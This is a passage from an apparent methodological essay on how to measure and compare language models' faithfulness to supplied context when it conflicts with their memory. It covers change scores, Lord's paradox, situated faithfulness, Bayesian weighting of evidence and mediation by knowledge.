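Change scores can favour firm memories because the passage's answer starts at a lower probability and can rise further. If X and Y both copied the passage and gave its answer a probability of 0.99, X's shift would be 11.5 and Y's 6.8, although they would behave identically. To match X's original shift of 6.9, Y would have to give the passage's answer a probability of 0.991.

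CCU and the rise in probability are less sensitive to very low starting points, but they still depend on where the model starts. A model that ends at a probability of 0.8 has a CCU of 0.80 if it started at 0.001 and 0.60 if it started at 0.5. Hagström and colleagues suspect this affected their own results. Instruction-tuned Qwen models scored especially poorly on CCU after further training, possibly because the training raised the probability of the context answer even without the context.

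There is still a good argument for the log-odds shift. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an answer, whatever the starting point. If models combined memory and evidence in this way, the shift would measure how much weight each model gives to the passage. X would treat the passage as multiplying the odds of the context answer by about 1,000, and Y by 36. X would then be the more responsive model, and only its firmer memory would keep it from giving the context answer more often.

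How far a passage shifts a model's log-odds often depends on how firmly the model remembered the original fact. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, small models consistently followed passages that contradicted facts they had learned with near certainty. When models copy the passage whatever they remember, the shift mostly measures how firm the memory was. Researchers can check for this by plotting each model's final log-odds against its starting log-odds. The shift is a fair measure if the points rise one for one, but the final probability is better if they lie on a flat line.

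Few closed models provide the probabilities that most change scores require, so Hagström and colleagues had to leave GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Command A out of their CCU results.

### Lord's paradox

Comparing changes and adjusting for the starting point can give opposite results. The psychometrician Frederic Lord described the problem in 1967 with the example of students who eat in a university's dining halls and are weighed in September and again in June. *Lord’s Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* illustrates it with simulated data for 100 women and 100 men. The women's average weight falls from 56.2 kg to 55.8 kg and the men's from 70.9 kg to 70.1 kg.

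One statistician compares the changes in weight and finds no significant difference between the sexes. Another uses regression to compare women and men who had the same weight in September, and finds that the men are heavier in June. Both calculations are correct. In this example, 63 kg is high for the women and low for the men, so a woman and a man who both weigh 63 kg in September will probably each be closer to the average for their own sex in June.

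The two statisticians define change differently. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* distinguishes a difference score, which is the second value minus the first, from a residual score, which is the second value minus the value predicted from the first.

The paradox also occurs with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model gives the context answer. In one of Van Breukelen's invented datasets, two groups of 1,000 people start at different levels and change in parallel. Comparing the changes gives an effect of exactly 0, but a regression that adjusts for the starting point gives 0.693, which means the odds of the outcome are twice as high in one group as in the other.

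The same choice arises with X and Y. Let k be the amount by which a model's final log-odds rise for each unit of its starting log-odds. After adjustment for the starting point, the difference between the models is

X − Y = (0 − 1.4) − k × (−6.9 + 2.2) = −1.4 + 4.7k

Comparing final answers sets k to 0, and comparing shifts sets it to 1. A regression instead estimates k from the data, using many questions for each model.

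| k | X − Y, in log-odds | Model that seems more responsive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (final answers only) | −1.4 | Y |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | Y |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | X |
| 1 (shift in log-odds) | +3.3 | X |

The ranking of X and Y reverses at a k of about 0.3. Change scores favour X, the model with the firmer memory, whenever the true k is below 1. Noise in the starting probabilities favours Y, because it lowers the k estimated by regression. If the true k were 0.5, X would be the more responsive model, but noise that halved the estimate to 0.25 would put Y ahead.

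Noise can even create an apparent difference where nothing has changed. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* simulates two groups of children who differ in ability and take a test twice. Their abilities stay the same, but their scores contain random errors. Comparing the changes in score correctly shows no systematic difference between the groups. Among children with the same first score, however, those from the abler group are more likely to have had bad luck on the first test, so on average they gain more on the second. A regression that adjusts for the first score would therefore wrongly suggest that the abler group had made more progress.

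In a randomised trial, the groups differ only by chance at the start, so the problem hardly arises. Researchers can't randomly assign memories to existing models. Van Breukelen concludes that neither method is guaranteed to be right for groups that already differ. Planting facts in models at chosen strengths comes closest to a randomised trial, but it isn't practical for most comparisons.

Whether to adjust also depends on which effect researchers want to measure. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* explains that adjusting for the starting value isolates the direct effect, while leaving it out gives the total effect. The two effects can have opposite signs. For language models, the direct effect is the difference in how models respond to evidence when their memories are equally strong, and the total effect also includes differences in what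 they know. *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* argues that change scores measure neither effect when the groups weren't randomised.

Regression or standardisation is therefore the better starting point for comparing models at equal memory strength, while change scores are more useful for studying one model on one question. For open-weight models, researchers can also publish the probability of the context answer with and without the passage for every question, so that readers can check whether the ranking of the models holds for every plausible value of k.

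## Should a fair comparison always remove the effect of knowledge?

Standardisation and regression treat the effect of knowledge as a distortion and remove it. That makes sense if a faithful model should follow the context however firmly it remembers a different answer. But a model that weighs the passage against what it knows should follow contradicting passages less often when it knows more, so a low context-following rate may reflect good judgement.

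Many methods assume that a model should follow the passage over what it already knows. One of them is context-aware decoding, which *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) describes. It compares a model's predictions with and without the passage and favours the words that the passage made more likely. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) give an example of how following the passage can go wrong. In May 2024 a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. Both answers were faithful to pages it had found, but one page was a joke on a forum and the other was a satirical article.

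Pham Van and Tran tested such methods on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly from memory, after making the supplied facts wrong. The model gave a wrong answer 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 48% with context-aware decoding, and 70% with a variant that adjusts the predictions more strongly the more the context changes them. But when the supplied facts were right, that variant scored higher than any other method they ran on that model.

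### Situated faithfulness

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, define situated faithfulness as the ability to answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They test every question twice, with a true passage and a false one, and average the results:

SF = (accuracy with true passages + accuracy with false passages) / 2

The questions come from six datasets. A language model wrote the false passages for most of them, but the researchers built a new dataset, RedditQA, from factual mistakes in real Reddit posts. People checked that each of its questions had a verifiable answer and that the post led to a wrong answer.

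When the prompt only told models to use the passage, they relied on it too much. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly closed-book, but only 15% with a false passage. The researchers tried two remedies. In self-guided reasoning, the model is told that the passage may be wrong and chooses whether to rely on it. In one version, it first writes one answer from memory and another from the passage, then reasons about which is more reliable. In rule-based reasoning, a fixed rule selects the answer, for example by keeping the closed-book answer if its probability is above a threshold.

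Self-guided reasoning worked better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while the threshold rule worked better for Llama-3-8B. Asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama correctly recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It still accepted a false passage about Philadelphia, and its stated reason was that it had no information about Daley's career elsewhere. Huang and colleagues then trained Llama on pairs of its own arguments to prefer the one defending the right answer over the one defending the wrong answer. This raised its score by 8.9 points over self-guided reasoning without training.

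| Model | Closed-book accuracy | SF, ordinary prompt | SF, best method | Highest possible SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 69.5 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 73.7 |

The ceiling in the last column follows from the definition of situated faithfulness. A model can in principle answer every question correctly with true passages, but with false ones it can rely only on its own knowledge, so the ceiling is halfway between its closed-book accuracy and 100%. This ceiling isn't quite strict, because GPT-4o mini answered 25% of one dataset correctly with false passages and only 20% closed-book. By design, then, models that know more can score higher. GPT-4o could have scored 70.8 by ignoring every passage, well above its score when it read them with the ordinary prompt.

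The score is also calculated as if half of all passages were false. On TriviaQA, self-guided reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with false passages from 12.3% to 71.3%, but lowered it with true ones from 96.0% to 92.3%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of passages are false. On Natural Questions, where the loss with true passages was larger, the threshold is 17%. The ordinary prompt could be the better choice for an archive with few false passages.

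### What a Bayesian reader would do

Bayes' rule states how far a passage should change a reader's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the passage is to make its claim if that claim is true than if the memory answer is true. When only two answers are possible, a source that is right about 95% of the time gives a ratio of about 20 to 1. Suppose two readers see the same passage from such a source.

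| | Firm memory | Weak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before reading | 99 to 1 against the claim | 2 to 1 against |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 to 1 in favour | 20 to 1 in favour |
| Odds after reading | about 5 to 1 against | 10 to 1 in favour |
| Probability that the claim is true | 17% | 91% |
| Best answer | Memory answer | Context answer |

Both readers give the passage the same weight, so their log-odds shift by the same amount, but only one should change its answer. If model A has firm memories of this kind for 80% of the questions and model B for 20%, A will follow the passage on 20% of the questions and B on 80%, even though both models give evidence the same weight.

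A comparison at equal memory strength would correctly show no difference between A and B, but it would rank both below a model that always follows the passage. On the firm-memory questions, that model would give up remembered answers that have an 83% chance of being right. Adjustment makes the models' memories comparable, but it doesn't determine how often a model should follow the passage.

The firm reader's confidence also has to be justified. Suppose another model gives its answers a probability of 99%, but only two thirds of them are right. That record puts the odds against the passage's claim at 2 to 1, and the model should accept it. Grouping answers by strength would still treat the two models' answers as equivalent. Instruction tuning made such overconfidence much more common in the models that *The Alignment Paradox* tested. To judge whether a model yields at the right times, researchers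 therefore need to know how often its memories are correct in each strength group.

Models also need to account for the quality of the evidence. Two independent passages, each with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, combine to 400 to 1, enough to turn odds of 99 to 1 against a claim into about 4 to 1 in favour. A second copy of the same passage should add almost nothing, yet in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave up many more of its answers from memory when it saw the same sentence twice. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating information from sources of low credibility can reverse models' usual preference for more credible ones.

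*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, weigh sources. Each model answered a question with a number, then learned what a named news site supposedly gave as the answer. How far the models moved barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.06 or less). Larger and newer models were better at judging claims, but no better at judging sources.

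In the same study, models with a wrong first answer made better use of the claims on datasets where they knew more. The ratio of changes towards the truth to changes away from it correlated at 0.58 with the accuracy of their first answers. If knowledge helps a model judge what it reads, removing the effect of knowledge also removes part of the skill being compared. But some datasets may be easier both to answer and to judge claims about.

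Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should change its beliefs more in response to reliable sources and to claims that bring it closer to the truth, and that it should keep a correct answer when a false claim contradicts it. The last requirement is stricter than Bayes' rule. A model has no way to distinguish the correct answers it holds weakly from the wrong ones, so it will sometimes give up a correct one for good reasons.

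Weighing the context against a model's own knowledge helps only if the model has useful knowledge. Pham Van and Tran built a system that lists what the model knows, estimates how reliable each statement is, and lets the user specify how often the context is right. When half of the contexts were right, the system with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B beat the best alternative by 21 points on a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. The advantage vanished as the share of right contexts approached 100%. On questions about housing law, where the models were wrong 60% of the time from memory, the system scored 2.0, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

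### Instructions to use only the document

A model has the strongest reason to ignore its memory when it is instructed to. A lawyer who asks what a contract says can check the reply against the contract, but not against the model's memory. The model's knowledge of other contracts is also poor evidence about the wording of this one. When the file lacks the answer, the model should say so, even if it could supply the missing fact from memory. *Thomson* tests for this with FaithEval's unanswerable questions.

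Bayes' rule allows an instruction to override prior knowledge. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes an observer who hears a statement about how often an event occurs and then sees new evidence. The evidence cannot change the observer's estimate if the observer treats the source of the statement as perfectly reliable or is told to assume the statement is true. Likewise, when a user tells a model to rely only on a document, prior odds of 99 to 1 no longer matter. The right context-following rate is then 100% at every memory strength, so any drop for firm memories is an error.

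*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compared two instructions on 100 PopQA questions, each with one false sentence as the document. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it less often: 6% of the time for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3.

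When every model scores 100%, there is no effect of knowledge to remove. The effect can reappear on harder material, as it did for GPT-5.2 with implausible passages in Sun, Bai and Dredze's context-only task. A different problem arises when models are told to use their own knowledge, because they can do so only if they have an answer of their own. DeepSeek followed the false sentence on 76% of the least-viewed subjects and 39% of the most-viewed, so some of its apparent disobedience may be due to not knowing the answer.

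Many users don't specify which source to trust, and even a user who wants the document's answer may want to know that it is probably false. A model can serve both kinds of user by giving the document's answer and disclosing the conflict, but a context-following rate doesn't measure the disclosure.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

*What Is Your Estimand?* advises researchers to define the quantity they want to estimate precisely and without relying on a statistical model. For context faithfulness, different people want to estimate different quantities.

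A buyer wants to know how a model will perform on their own questions. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) defines a model's overall value as how well it would do on average if the whole target population used it. If the documents are reliable, the corresponding figure here is the unadjusted context-following rate on the buyer's mix of questions. Of the imaginary models L and S, L is more likely to follow the context at equal memory strength, but S follows it more often overall (82.0% against 75.6%), so a buyer whose questions resemble the test should choose S.

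The best objection is that a benchmark rarely has the same mix of memory strengths as the buyer's work. If the buyer's questions are about internal records that neither model has seen, nearly all of them belong in the weak-memory group, where L scores 98% and S 90%, so the buyer should choose L. Buyers who can't run their own test can weight the published rates for each strength group by their own estimate of the mix. If some of the documents are wrong, buyers should compare the models' accuracy instead.

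A training method that made a model forget facts would raise its context-following rate without making it any more likely to accept evidence that contradicts what it still knows. Researchers comparing methods can detect this by comparing rates at equal strength, but only if they measure strength again after training. If they fix the strength groups before training, as in the distillation experiment by Xu and colleagues, any forgotten facts would stay in the strong group and make the method look successful. Forgetting matters even to a developer who only wants the model to stick to documents, because the model will do worse when there is no document.

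### Is knowledge part of the effect of scale?

Larger models usually know more, so anyone asking how scale affects faithfulness has to decide whether to count the effect of that knowledge as part of the effect of scale. This requires distinguishing confounders from mediators, a distinction that *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains with causal diagrams.

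A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose a company applies a new training method only to models that already know a lot. Prior knowledge then determines which models get the method and also lowers their context-following rates, so the method looks worse than it is unless the comparison adjusts for prior knowledge.

Scale increases knowledge, and knowledge makes a model less likely to accept a contradicting passage. Knowledge is therefore a mediator, a variable that lies between the cause and the outcome. Adjusting for it removes this indirect effect and leaves only the direct effect of scale, such as better reading. That is appropriate if the aim is to measure the direct effect, but if the aim is to measure the total effect, it introduces what Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias.

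If L and S differed only in scale, the total effect of scale would be −6.4 points, made up of a direct effect of +14 and an effect through knowledge of −20.4. Scale would then lower context-following overall, even though it made models more willing to follow evidence at a given level of knowledge. One reason to use the total effect is that nobody can deploy the larger model without its knowledge. However, knowledge also depends on the training data and the subject, so the total may not carry over to another model family or to unfamiliar questions, which is a reason to use the direct effect.

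Adjusting for a mediator shrinks an effect when the direct and indirect routes work in the same direction, but can increase it or reverse its sign when they work in opposite directions. In a same-direction example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a total effect of 0.48 falls to a direct effect of 0.35. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulate data in which education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduces smoking, which lowers the risk, so adjusting for smoking removes this protective route and raises the estimate to 13 points. With L and S, the routes also work in opposite directions, and adjustment reverses the sign.

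Even an estimate of the direct effect can be wrong if something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a puzzle about birth weight. Babies of smokers have a higher death rate than babies of non-smokers overall, but a lower one among babies with a low birth weight. One explanation is that low birth weight in a non-smoker's baby is more likely to have a more harmful cause, such as malnutrition.

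Grouping questions by memory strength could mislead in the same way. A small model's firm memories are probably mostly of famous facts, while a large model's also include obscure ones. If false claims about famous facts are easier to recognise, the small model will reject more false claims than the large model at the same memory strength, which will make the large model look more willing to accept evidence than it is. Comparing both models on the same questions, with a question effect in the regression, reduces this problem because each fact is equally famous for both.
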